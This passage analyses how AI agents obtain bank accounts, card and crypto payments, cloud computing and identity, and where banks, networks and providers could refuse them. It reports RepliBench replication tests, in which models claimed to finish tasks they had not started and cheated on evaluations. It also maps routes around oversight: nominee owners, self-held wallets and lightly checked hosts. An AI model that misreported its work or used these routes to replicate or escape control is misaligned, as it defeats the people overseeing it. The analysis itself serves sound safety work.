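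These reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the rules. Filing one doesn't oblige the bank to close the account, and most closures are made under the contract with the customer. Meow reserves the right to suspend or end a customer's access at any time, with or without a reason or notice. It can also demand more information and restrict the account while it waits. Separately, the customer identification rule requires banks to have procedures for closing an account when they have tried and failed to verify the customer's identity.

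The company can usually act faster than the bank. If Dana disconnects the agent from Meow's dashboard, the agent loses access at its next request. In thirty days, an agent with an API key could make many payments before the bank had finished looking into the first unusual one.

Getting money back is harder. Customers accept full responsibility for all activity in their account, and Meow warns that federal consumer protections for electronic transfers may not apply to businesses. If a customer sends more than $500 in stablecoins (cryptocurrency pegged to an ordinary currency) to the wrong address, Meow may try to recover them as a courtesy. It charges $500 or 5 per cent of what it recovers, whichever is greater, so a company that got back $600 would keep $100.

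### People who lend their names

Someone who lends their name to a company without running it can pass every check when the account is opened, because the person is real, the documents are genuine and they sign willingly. The only false claim is that they manage the company, and on the first day there is no management for the bank to observe. Interviewing every applicant would not reliably catch this, because the person could prepare answers that an honest founder might not have yet.

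Knowingly making a false statement to an insured bank to influence its decision is a federal crime, which provides some deterrence. But the law deters only people who know they are lying at the start. Dana might have been sincere when she signed, then stopped paying attention in the autumn.

Most rules about nominees, people who lend their names to someone else's company or account, assume that the nominee is acting for another human. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021 to make companies report their owners to FinCEN, excludes a nominee acting for "another individual" from its definition of beneficial owner and requires the company to report that other individual instead. If the nominee acted for software, the company would have no one else to report. The law would probably treat the nominee as the beneficial owner, but investigators who found the nominee would not have found the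 software making the decisions.

Monitoring is more likely than the opening check to expose a name-lender, because the bank can see how the account is used. If the bicycle company starts receiving money from hundreds of strangers and sending it abroad the same afternoon, the activity no longer matches the business it described. A bank employee can call Dana and ask what the payments were for. Unlike most people who run a company, a name-lender often can't answer. The bank might also notice the same person representing several unrelated companies. Meow reuses a person's identity check for any other business that the same user administers, which saves the customer time but also leaves a record connecting the businesses.

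Meow's approval rule probably does more to discourage name-lending than anything in the application, because it requires a person to keep approving payments. But an approval shows only that somebody clicked. Meow logs the time and identity behind every action an agent takes, so it could in principle notice that Dana had approved each of an agent's 400 draft payments within a couple of seconds. Banking law does not require it to look for this, though. Banks monitor accounts to find crime, and a company whose software pays real suppliers on time will give the bank little reason to ask whether a human is reviewing the payments.

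Instructions sent at three in the morning, or dozens of near-identical ones in a minute, used to suggest that a program had taken over a bank account. A bank that openly welcomes agents has to expect such instructions from honest customers. In return, it can tell which instructions came from an agent if customers connect through the official route. For detecting stolen accounts, that seems a reasonable trade-off. It does not help much when an owner is no longer involved in the business, because that owner's agent looks the same as everyone else's.

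### The narrowing of ownership disclosure

Until 2025 the United States was building a second source of information about who is behind a company. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, most small companies had to report to FinCEN every individual who owned at least 25 per cent of the company and everyone, not just one person, who exercised "substantial control" over it. The bicycle company would have reported Dana and anyone else with a real say over its important decisions. The register was not public, but investigators could use it, and so could banks with the customer's consent.

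FinCEN had expected the requirement to cover roughly 32 million companies. In March 2025, after more than a year of litigation, it issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, including the bicycle company. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the change as relief for small businesses from a burdensome regulation. The Treasury also found, as the Act requires for an exemption, that reports from domestic companies would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to law enforcement or national security agencies. FinCEN pointed out that banks would still collect ownership information when companies opened accounts.

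Campaigners for financial transparency, including the FACT Coalition and Transparency International's US branch, replied that anonymous American companies were the problem Congress had passed the law to address. They also objected that the rule exempts companies formed in the United States even when all their owners live abroad, and so exempts most of the companies that had worried investigators.

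The critics have the stronger argument about banks. A bank can largely take the customer's word about ownership, and a separate filing would have let it check that claim. The gain would have been modest, though, because companies also reported their own owners to FinCEN, and a determined liar could have given both the same false information. The register would have done more to catch careless applicants and expose people who had never expected to make a false statement to a federal agency.

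FinCEN then also eased the requirements for banks. Under the 2016 version of the beneficial-owner rule, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opened a new account. Under an order of 13 February 2026, the bank has to do so only when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns of facts that call the earlier information into question, or when its own risk procedures require it. FinCEN reasoned that repeating the checks for existing customers was costly and mostly duplicated earlier work.

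That is fair for a stable company with a dozen accounts, but it creates a problem when a company changes hands. Opening a second account used to be one of the few fixed occasions when a bank would discover that Dana had left. Now the bank has to find out some other way, such as from an unanswered letter.

The 25 per cent test and the control test still apply when a company opens its first account. Meow's terms, updated on 28 September 2026, require customers to provide whatever it needs to verify "your 25%+ owners, and a control person". Domestic companies have been exempt from reporting to FinCEN since March 2025, but the exemption rests on a Treasury decision, not a change in the statute. A federal appeals court upheld the Corporate Transparency Act as constitutional in December 2025, so a later administration could require domestic companies to report again.

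Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Its companies must declare on a public register anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove a majority of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. The five friends' shares would not put them on the register. Nor would the shares of four owners with exactly a quarter each, though an American bank would have to identify all four. But at least one director must be human, and since November 2025 Britain has been phasing in compulsory identity verification for directors and controlling owners.

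The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, sets the ownership threshold at 25 per cent or more and requires a separate check for control by other means. If neither test identifies anyone, the company's senior managers are recorded instead. Nominee directors and shareholders must also disclose their status and say whom they are acting for. This rule depends on nominees declaring themselves, and someone in Dana's position, who has merely stopped reading what the agent sends her, would have nobody to declare.

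## Cards, payment mandates and crypto wallets for AI agents

Dana's agent can now draft payments from the bicycle company's bank account, but most online shops expect a card. Suppose the agent needs to buy a $40 file of second-hand bicycle prices. Dana can give it restricted use of the company's credit card, or the agent can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet it holds itself. Several firms can stop the card payment, while the wallet payment usually needs only the seller's agreement.

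### Signing a mandate

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with more than 60 partner companies. It is built around mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has agreed to. Anyone can use the signature to check which key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* links a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the user is buying, to a Payment Mandate, which covers how the user pays for it.

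If Dana is at her computer, the purchase goes roughly as follows. The later steps come from a summary by Eco, a stablecoin company.

1. The agent finds the file, and the seller sends back a checkout with the item, price and terms.
2. Dana reads the checkout and approves it, which signs both mandates.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the firm that stores Dana's card details, and to the card network if there is one. If the mandate passes their checks, the agent receives a payment credential.
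4. The agent gives the seller this credential and the Checkout Mandate. The seller confirms that the mandate matches the checkout it created and asks its payment processor to collect the money.
5. The bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment, and both sides receive receipts.

According to PayPal, the bank or network runs its ordinary card check, using its standard risk models plus the information in the mandate. PayPal also mentions curated lists of trusted participants, so someone decides which firms may take part.

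The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping, can carry mandates from the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). UCP requires the signature on the buyer's side to cover the seller's signed terms, so neither side can easily claim later that the price was different. But the August 2026 version of UCP uses AP2 only when both the seller and the agent's platform support it, so other sales produce no mandate.

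Dana can also be away when the agent buys, if she signs open mandates in advance. These contain limits instead of a finished checkout. They might allow any file of bicycle prices from three named sellers for up to $50. The record would show whether the cardholder approved a particular purchase or a range of them, which Mastercard's announcement about the cinema tickets left unclear. An open mandate is weaker evidence of control, though, because if the limits are wide enough, Dana has agreed to almost anything the agent might do.

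### Tokens on the Visa and Mastercard networks

In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for AI agents, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both rely on tokenisation, which the networks already used for phone payments. The network first approves the company that provides the agent. Dana then adds her card, her bank confirms that she is the cardholder, and the network issues a token, which is a substitute card number. The token is tied to that agent and to the limits Dana has set, so a thief who copied it could do little with it elsewhere. When the agent pays, the network matches the token to the real card and passes the request to her bank, marked as coming from an agent.

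In October 2025, Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell them from unknown bots before anyone tries to pay. Mastercard and Google followed in March 2026 with Verifiable Intent, which creates a signed record of the user's instructions, much like an AP2 mandate. A mandate that records what Dana wanted works together with a token that limits what the agent can spend.

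### Cancelling a payment and disputing a charge

Dana can cancel the token without replacing her card. Her bank can also suspend it, and the network can withdraw approval from the agent's provider, which would stop that provider's agents for every customer. These steps affect only future payments. Once the bank has approved the $40, Dana has to seek a refund or dispute the charge to get her money back.

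AP2 provides evidence for disputes, but card-network rules and ordinary law still determine who pays. If a thief uses a credit card, US law limits the cardholder's liability to $50, even on business cards. The network's rules divide the loss between the bank and the seller. Online sellers often bear it unless the bank authenticated the customer at checkout. If a purchase never arrives, the buyer can ask the bank to reverse the charge, which takes the money back from the seller.

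Mistakes by the agent are harder to resolve. Suppose it mistakenly buys a file of motorcycle prices that the seller described accurately, and the purchase falls within an open mandate. Dana probably has to pay, because she authorised that range of purchases and the seller delivered what it promised. She might complain to the agent's provider, but its terms probably limit what it owes her. If the agent went outside the mandate, Dana has a much better case, and the signed limits are her best evidence. Even then, courts would have to decide how the federal rule applies to her own software, because the rule defines unauthorised use as use by "a person" without authority.

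### A wallet without an application

To create a crypto wallet, the agent's software generates a random number so large that nobody could realistically guess it. This number is the secret key. A standard calculation turns the secret key into a public key, and another turns the public key into an address where people can send money. These calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The process takes a fraction of a second.

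Before an agent can spend from a wallet, someone has to send it money or the agent has to earn some. Agents mostly pay with stablecoins. The best known are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, and each company holds reserves to try to keep its coin at one dollar. The wallet's software spends a token by signing a transfer with the wallet's secret key. The computers that maintain the blockchain check the signature but not who signed.

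The key to an agent's crypto wallet sits on a computer that someone owns or rents, and a person with full access to that computer can often copy it, so saying that the agent "holds" the key can be misleading. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes secure hardware that can prove it never exposed the key. This would stop the owner from reading the key, though the owner could still shut the computer down. Many commercial agent wallets are less independent than this and resemble an account with a payment company, because the provider keeps the key and enforces spending limits set by the customer.

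### Paying through x402

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402 in May 2025. The name comes from 402, "Payment Required", a response code that the designers of the web reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. The usual version of the purchase works like this:

1. The agent requests the file from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price of $40 in USDC, the blockchain to use and the seller's address.
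3. The agent signs an authorisation to move exactly that amount to that address. It expires after a set time and works only once.
4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
5. The seller checks the signature and the wallet's balance, usually through a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain on the seller's behalf.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer, and the server sends the file with a receipt.

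The seller doesn't need the buyer to have an account or provide a name or card number. But if the file is useless, Dana's agent can't get its $40 back unless the seller chooses to return it.

The following table compares who could have refused the purchase.

| Party | Card with a token or mandate | Self-held wallet with x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Can withhold approval or cancel the token | Can stop it only by controlling the key or the agent |
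| Agent's provider | Can block the purchase | Can block it if it runs the agent |
| Credential provider | Can refuse the payment credential | Not involved |
| Card network | Can decline, or remove the agent's provider | Not involved |
| Dana's bank | Can decline | Not involved, though it might have refused a transfer that funded the wallet |
| Seller | Can refuse | Can refuse |
| Seller's payment service | Processor can decline | Facilitator can decline, but the seller can use another or do without |
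| Stablecoin issuer | Not involved | Can freeze either wallet, but does not approve each payment |
| Blockchain's operators | Not involved | Can leave a transfer out, but rarely do |

The wallet's main advantage is its low cost for tiny payments. A typical American card processor charges an online seller 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, which comes to $1.46 on the $40 file. For a database query costing a tenth of a cent, the fixed charge alone would be 300 times the price. Xu is right that cards are poorly suited to such payments, and most purchases made through x402 have been of this size.

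### How much agents spend

Figures for card payments by AI agents come mainly from the card networks, which have an interest in showing progress. In December 2025, Visa said it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent-initiated transactions. Visa handles hundreds of millions of payments a day, so these were trials. Mastercard's Australian announcement described two purchases.

Blockchains are public, so outsiders can count x402 payments, but the counts are much harder to interpret. The project's website at one point advertised about 75 million transactions worth $24 million over 30 days, or roughly 32 cents each. In March 2026 the news site CoinDesk, using blockchain data from the analytics firm Artemis, reported a volume of about $28,000 a day, around a thirtieth of what the website's figure implies. Artemis judged that about half the transactions were artificial, including people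 paying themselves.

Some of the earlier surge had little to do with agents shopping. In October 2025 speculators used x402 to buy newly created tokens, notably PING, and each purchase counted as a payment. A developer who tests a server by paying it a cent a thousand times also adds a thousand transactions. Analysts can look for money that circles among a few wallets, or for long runs of identical payments, but the blockchain does not record whether buyers wanted what they bought. Sellers' records of customers and deliveries would be better evidence.

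On these figures, real commerce through x402 in March was probably worth less than the takings of one busy supermarket. Agents have improved since then and the total may well have grown, but the number of transactions would be a poor measure of that growth because it costs so little to inflate.

### Freezing tokens and cashing out

Circle and Tether can freeze their stablecoins even in self-held wallets. Each company built a blocklist into the program that runs its token. Once the issuer adds an address, the tokens there cannot move, even though the holder still has the secret key. In August 2022, when the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixed users' cryptocurrency to hide its origin, Circle froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin, USDC, at the listed addresses.

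Tether uses this power far more than Circle does. AMLBot, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $3.3 billion frozen by Tether between 2023 and 2025, across more than 7,000 addresses, and about $109 million frozen by Circle, which generally waits for a legal requirement. Both act on theft reports, sanctions or court orders, and an agent that buys data with its own money gives nobody a reason to report it. Freezing can also come too late, because a transfer settles within seconds and an investigation takes days. Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies have no issuer that could freeze them.

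The other main check comes when someone exchanges tokens for bank money. Exchanges in the United States and the European Union have to identify their customers, much as banks do. In the example, the agent never uses an exchange. The seller of the bicycle data does, because it needs dollars to pay its rent, so the exchange identifies the seller. The exchange may see that the money came from an unfamiliar address, but it has no routine way to learn that software controlled that address.

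In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires licensed stablecoin issuers to back every dollar of tokens with cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets, and to publish the composition of their reserves monthly. They must also run anti-money-laundering programmes and be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens when a lawful order requires it, an ability that Circle and Tether had already chosen to build. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It does not require issuers to identify everyone who later receives a token.

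The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied to stablecoins since June 2024. Only an authorised bank or electronic-money institution may issue a token pegged to a single currency, and it must redeem the token at face value on request. A separate regulation on transfers of funds, in force since December 2024, makes exchanges and similar firms record who sends and receives each transfer. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-held wallet, the firm must also check whether the customer controls that wallet. The regulation does not cover transfers made directly between two self-held wallets. It would therefore usually not cover an AI agent's purchase from a seller if both hold their own keys.

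### Whether wallets remove the need for a responsible person

Xu argues that AI agents today depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys, and that blockchains end this dependence because anyone can generate a key and start trading. Agents would "no longer need humans to open bank accounts, sign contracts, or process payments".

Xu's claim about payment is largely correct. An agent with a funded wallet can buy the $40 file without any institution recording a responsible person. Gong maintains that the demand behind such a purchase ultimately comes from a human or institution, even when software starts the purchase. That describes Dana's agent well, but it fits less well if Dana closes the company and the program keeps running, because then nobody's instructions explain the next purchase.

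Contracts are more difficult. Xu's substitute for courts is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the buyer's money and releases it when a condition is met. In Xu's example, one agent hires another for a computation, and the program pays once it has verified a proof that the work is complete. This works if a program can verify the result. A program could confirm that the bicycle file is the exact one the seller listed, but not whether the prices in it were made up. Dana's company could sue over invented prices, while an agent using a wallet with no person behind it would have to accept the loss or stop buying from that seller.

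The agent is also limited by what sellers will accept. It can buy data, software services and some computing power with stablecoins. It could not rent Andon Market's premises or employ its staff with a wallet alone, because the landlord wanted a tenant it could sue and an employer has to exist in law. Xu hopes agents will also bid for processors from their own wallets and negotiate electricity prices directly with producers. But the owners of those processors and power stations would still have their own bills, taxes and regulators, and could refuse to sell.

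Wallets therefore let an AI agent make only small digital purchases without a responsible person. This gap still matters, because a modest program can keep running without land or employees if it has somewhere to run and enough money to pay for it.

### Amazon's attempts to keep agents out

Sellers can refuse agents on both routes if they can detect them. Amazon's suit against Perplexity began as a dispute over identifying agents. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short label called the user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that revealed its agent. Amazon's complaint, quoted by the security blog Educated Guesswork, alleged that the agent's activity appeared to come from Google Chrome. Before the Comet browser's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the shop.

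The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity in August partly because the company's instructions went through the customer's device. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) describes how Comet's agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return. Amazon relied on a 2016 decision in favour of Facebook, against a company that continued to cause messages to be sent on Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Smith replied that the earlier court had assumed access without discussing it. He also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping the agent gain access.

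The judges limited their ruling to these facts, so an agent that logs in from its provider's own servers could fare worse. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because customers who choose to use an agent may not blame Amazon when the agent shops badly.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" in its filing, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. After the court refused on 10 September, the case returned to the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted.

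Amazon acted faster against Meta, whose new AI assistant, Muse, shops for its users. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta declined. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, and users saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, which customers had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

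The technical block did within days what the lawsuit had not done in ten months, but it works only while Amazon can recognise the agent. The contract claim may help with agents Amazon cannot recognise, if a court accepts that the terms bind the agent's provider as well as the customer. Perplexity did not agree to those terms by opening a shopper's account, so Amazon may have to show that Perplexity agreed in some other way or induced customers to break them.

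Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse. Perplexity has accused it of protecting its advertising and upselling, and PPC Land notes that Amazon was itself testing "Buy For Me", a feature that buys from other companies' websites. Amazon's objections to unlabelled agents and stored passwords may be sincere, but they have little to do with whether a person is responsible for the agent, since Comet and Muse were both acting for customers with Amazon accounts. A small data seller that accepts x402 payments has no such accounts to check and no advertising business to protect, so it would probably sell the $40 file to any wallet that paid.

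## Tests of whether an AI can get money, computing power and an identity by itself

An AI agent with a funded wallet could buy data from such a seller, but it would also need a computer to run on and, for most larger purposes, a bank account. Andon Labs arranged these for its shop agent, and Dana would arrange them for hers. An agent without a cooperating human would have to get them itself. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published RepliBench, a benchmark that measures how close models are to being able to do this.

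RepliBench concerns autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that can spread across the internet. Replication makes it harder to shut a system down by revoking its access. A cloud provider can close one account in minutes, but that achieves little if copies are already running elsewhere.

### What RepliBench tests

*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, identifies four things a model would have to do to replicate itself: get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), acquire money or computing power, install a working copy on a new machine, and keep control of that machine for a long time. It divides these into 86 smaller tasks that an agent could attempt, and tests five models on them.

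Some sources give different counts. The abstract on the AI Security Institute's website gives "201" task families, which is almost certainly 20 followed by a footnote number, since 86 tasks could not make up 201 families. The Institute's blog post *RepliBench* gives 20 families, but it gives 65 tasks in its opening and 86 in a caption, so 65 may be left over from an earlier draft. The post also mentions seven models, but its main chart shows only the five best, which probably explains why the abstract says five.

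The tasks about money and computing power are the most directly relevant to institutions. In one, the agent signs up for an Amazon Web Services account and confirms an email address and phone number. In others, it creates a bitcoin wallet and sends a payment, or tries to persuade people to give it money. In the identity task, it must get a made-up person through a simple "know your customer" check.

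The researchers ran all of these tests in a sealed environment and, where they could, used imitations of outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors. This was responsible, but the imitations don't make some of the checks that a real provider can make, such as phoning the applicant or noticing many similar applications on the same morning.

The Institute also tested each component separately, so a model that failed the identity check could still attempt the installation task. It reasons that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can might still be unable to combine them. It therefore treats failure as stronger evidence than success. However, the inference from failure holds only if every task is necessary. Failing the identity check would keep a program out of ordinary finance, but it might still replicate if it could pay a host from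 a wallet.

### The results in early 2025

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a pass@10 score above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

Pass@10 is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so pass@10 is about 65 per cent. A success rate of only 7 per cent per attempt is enough to raise pass@10 above 50 per cent.

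This measure is too generous when a failed attempt makes later ones harder. A program can usually retry a failed installation, but a bank that has just received nine forged applications may well refuse the tenth and start an investigation. The success rate on a single attempt is a better guide for any step that involves an application. The difference between the two measures grows when a task has several steps in a row. A model with a 10 per cent chance at each of three steps would get through all three at the first try about once in a thousand.

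The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing a suitably sized server and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success at getting money out of simulated people. Every model failed the identity check, and the Institute concluded that they would face "significant barriers" to traditional finance "without human enablers". A person willing to lend a model their name would pass the same check.

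Models may have failed some tasks they were able to do. The Institute saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. A more compliant model with the same skills would have scored higher.

Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its publications, includes a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Those evaluations tested hacking, but models could also cheat on tests of getting money, computing power or an identity.

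### Results since then

The AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. These are success rates on part of the benchmark, so they can't be compared with the earlier pass@10 scores.

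The five strongest models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining computing power and money, but still struggled to install copies on new machines and to keep access to them. The Institute grouped these results by stage and gave no separate figure for the identity check, so it is unclear whether any model had started to pass it.

Simulated sales and sign-ups are also weak evidence of what would happen over months, because real customers ask for refunds and real providers suspend accounts. A program trying to replicate would have to complete many such steps in order without anyone noticing. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score would not mean that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try to without prompting.

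The Institute's blog listed no newer RepliBench results in late November 2026, but Anthropic had by then run its own tests. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story from October, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests that left out some security steps. This suggests that strong models can now install a working copy of themselves, a weak point in 2025, when they face few security barriers. The tests provide little evidence of whether the models could get past the omitted security steps or a bank's checks.

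GLM-5.2 is also an open model. Anyone can download its weights, so the first of RepliBench's four requirements largely doesn't apply to models like it. The Institute found that on hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Guarding the weights of a leading model therefore helps for a while, but probably for less than a year.

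### Forged documents and faces

The failed identity check was the most reassuring result in RepliBench. But better image generators came out soon after the tests, and the Institute predicted that later models would do substantially better.

Human criminals already use AI to forge identity evidence. In November 2024 the US Treasury's FinCEN bureau said in an alert that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, including fake or altered identity documents that customers submitted when opening accounts. The alert included no estimate of how many forgeries had succeeded.

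*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that fraud and scams using AI-generated content were well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remained limited. The report covers AI-enabled crime in general, and the data on forged identities are no better. Official fraud statistics generally record the type of fraud and the amount lost, but seldom whether a forger used AI.

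Counts of detected forgeries also leave out the forgeries that got through. A bank that caught 90 forged passports last year might have missed 10 or 900, and its records would look the same. A rise in detections can mean more forgery or better detection. Researchers can measure the detection rate only by submitting forgeries they have made themselves and counting how many get through. RepliBench did something like this, but it tested the forger's ability, and against a deliberately simple system.

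A bank's check is usually harder to pass than the Institute's simple check. Many firms compare an applicant's details with other records, and some ask for live video as well as a photograph. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology revised its identity guidelines for federal agencies in 2025 and told them to defend against forged media. Model-made evidence could not pass the simple check in early 2025, which suggests that it would also have failed at most real banks at the time. If such evidence passed the simple check today, that would not show that it could pass a real bank's check.

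Judging whether a licence or a face is genuine by how it looks gets harder each year, for both human and automated examiners. Other parts of an identity check do not depend on appearance. The chip in a modern passport carries data signed with the issuing country's secret key, and a better image generator does not help a forger produce that signature. A lookup in a government register fails if the person does not exist, however good the photograph is.

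Checking signatures and registers instead of pictures would make things harder for the many honest applicants who have no passport. The change would also make software without a human helper more dependent on finding someone willing to lend it their name.

### Opening a cloud account

Software with no other computer to run on needs a cloud provider, which rents out computers by the hour. Large providers typically ask a new customer for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. They send codes by email and text to check that the applicant can read messages at that address and number. To establish identity, they mostly rely on the card as evidence that a bank has already identified its holder, as Luna's wholesalers did.

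American law does not generally require anything closer to a bank's procedure. The Department of Commerce proposed such a requirement on 29 January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), US providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign people who opened or held accounts. The law firm Crowell & Moring says providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers ran similar programmes, and to report certain transactions involving large AI models that someone could use for malicious cyber activity.

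The Commerce Department took comments until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed and not enacted. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one, a 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. The other, which he issued in January 2021, concerns foreign hackers who rent American servers and would still give Commerce a basis for the identity checks.

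Even if the rule had been finished, it would have left a large gap. Providers would have had to determine which customers were foreign, but not verify the identities of American ones. A US company whose owner had stopped paying attention to its AI agent would only have had to show that it was American.

Cloud providers have better controls once an account is open. They meter each customer's use and can suspend a server within minutes. Suspension also prevents most of the later loss, because computing power, unlike money, can't be taken now and used later. But providers need a reason to act, such as an unpaid bill or a spam complaint, and they have none if a program pays for one server and draws no attention.

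Customers can also go elsewhere. Small hosting firms vary a good deal in what they ask for, and the US proposal would have applied only to American providers and their foreign resellers. Some software may not need a host at all, and in that case no cloud provider could refuse it service or close its account. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic estimates that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves on small devices, and warns that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down".

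### Renting one chip or several hundred

No natural line separates small from large computing capacity, but American export law now provides a convenient one. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

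The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that pool their resources count together.

The table compares three sizes of rental, assuming that an H100 costs $3 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. Real prices vary. The last column shows how many sales a program would need each day to cover its rent if each sale brought in 32 cents, the average x402 payment implied by the project's own figures.

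| Chips | Rent per day | Rent per year | Electricity | 32-cent sales needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $72 | About $26,000 | 1.4 kilowatts | 225 |
| 8 (one server) | $576 | About $210,000 | 11 kilowatts | 1,800 |
| 760 | About $55,000 | About $20 million | About 1.1 megawatts | 171,000 |

One chip can run a modest model, and a card or prepaid balance is enough to rent the chip. The largest open models need at least a full server. In both cases, the provider can stop the service as soon as the money runs out, so it has little reason to investigate the customer.

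Renting 760 chips for a year is more like signing Andon Market's lease. Providers usually set low limits on powerful processors for new accounts, and staff can turn down a request to raise them. For $20 million a year, a provider will want a contract and either payment in advance or evidence that the customer can pay. If the customer defaults, the provider is left with idle chips, so it needs a company it can sue.

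Building a data centre of this size means dealing with more people, including planners, insurers and builders. Chip makers choose which orders to fill, and a utility has to supply as much power as roughly 900 American homes use. Any of these parties could refuse, and most would want to meet somebody. A program could hire a person to attend those meetings, but that person would then be well placed to see what was going on.

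The export rule adds a legal reason to look at large customers, though for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing foreign companies from using remote data centres to get around restrictions on shipping chips. Data-centre operators will have to know where a large customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, but not whether a human directs the customer. An American company run by software would fall outside the rule. Still, an operator that has traced a customer's ownership is better able to notice that nobody seems to be in charge.

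Access to large amounts of computing power is thus a fairly robust chokepoint, mostly because of the money required. It would weaken if AI companies became such common customers that providers sold them hundreds of chips through a web form, or if a few chips could do what hundreds do now. Computing needs are already falling to some extent, as smaller models match what larger ones could do a year or two earlier.

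### The 2026 judgement on loss of control

In their February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them. Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities but "not at levels that would enable loss of control".

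The review cites identity checks as one example of a replication step that models could not reliably complete. It also gives evidence that they failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. But its chart of replication tasks shows results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, so the evidence for this part of the judgement was about a year old when the review was published.

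The part about longer tasks has also become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues noted that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have grown about 2.7-fold between February and December 2026. The doubling has sped up on the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks. Together with Anthropic's replication tests, this makes AI systems' lack of skill a weaker reason for confidence than it was in February, so confidence depends more on institutions being able to refuse them.

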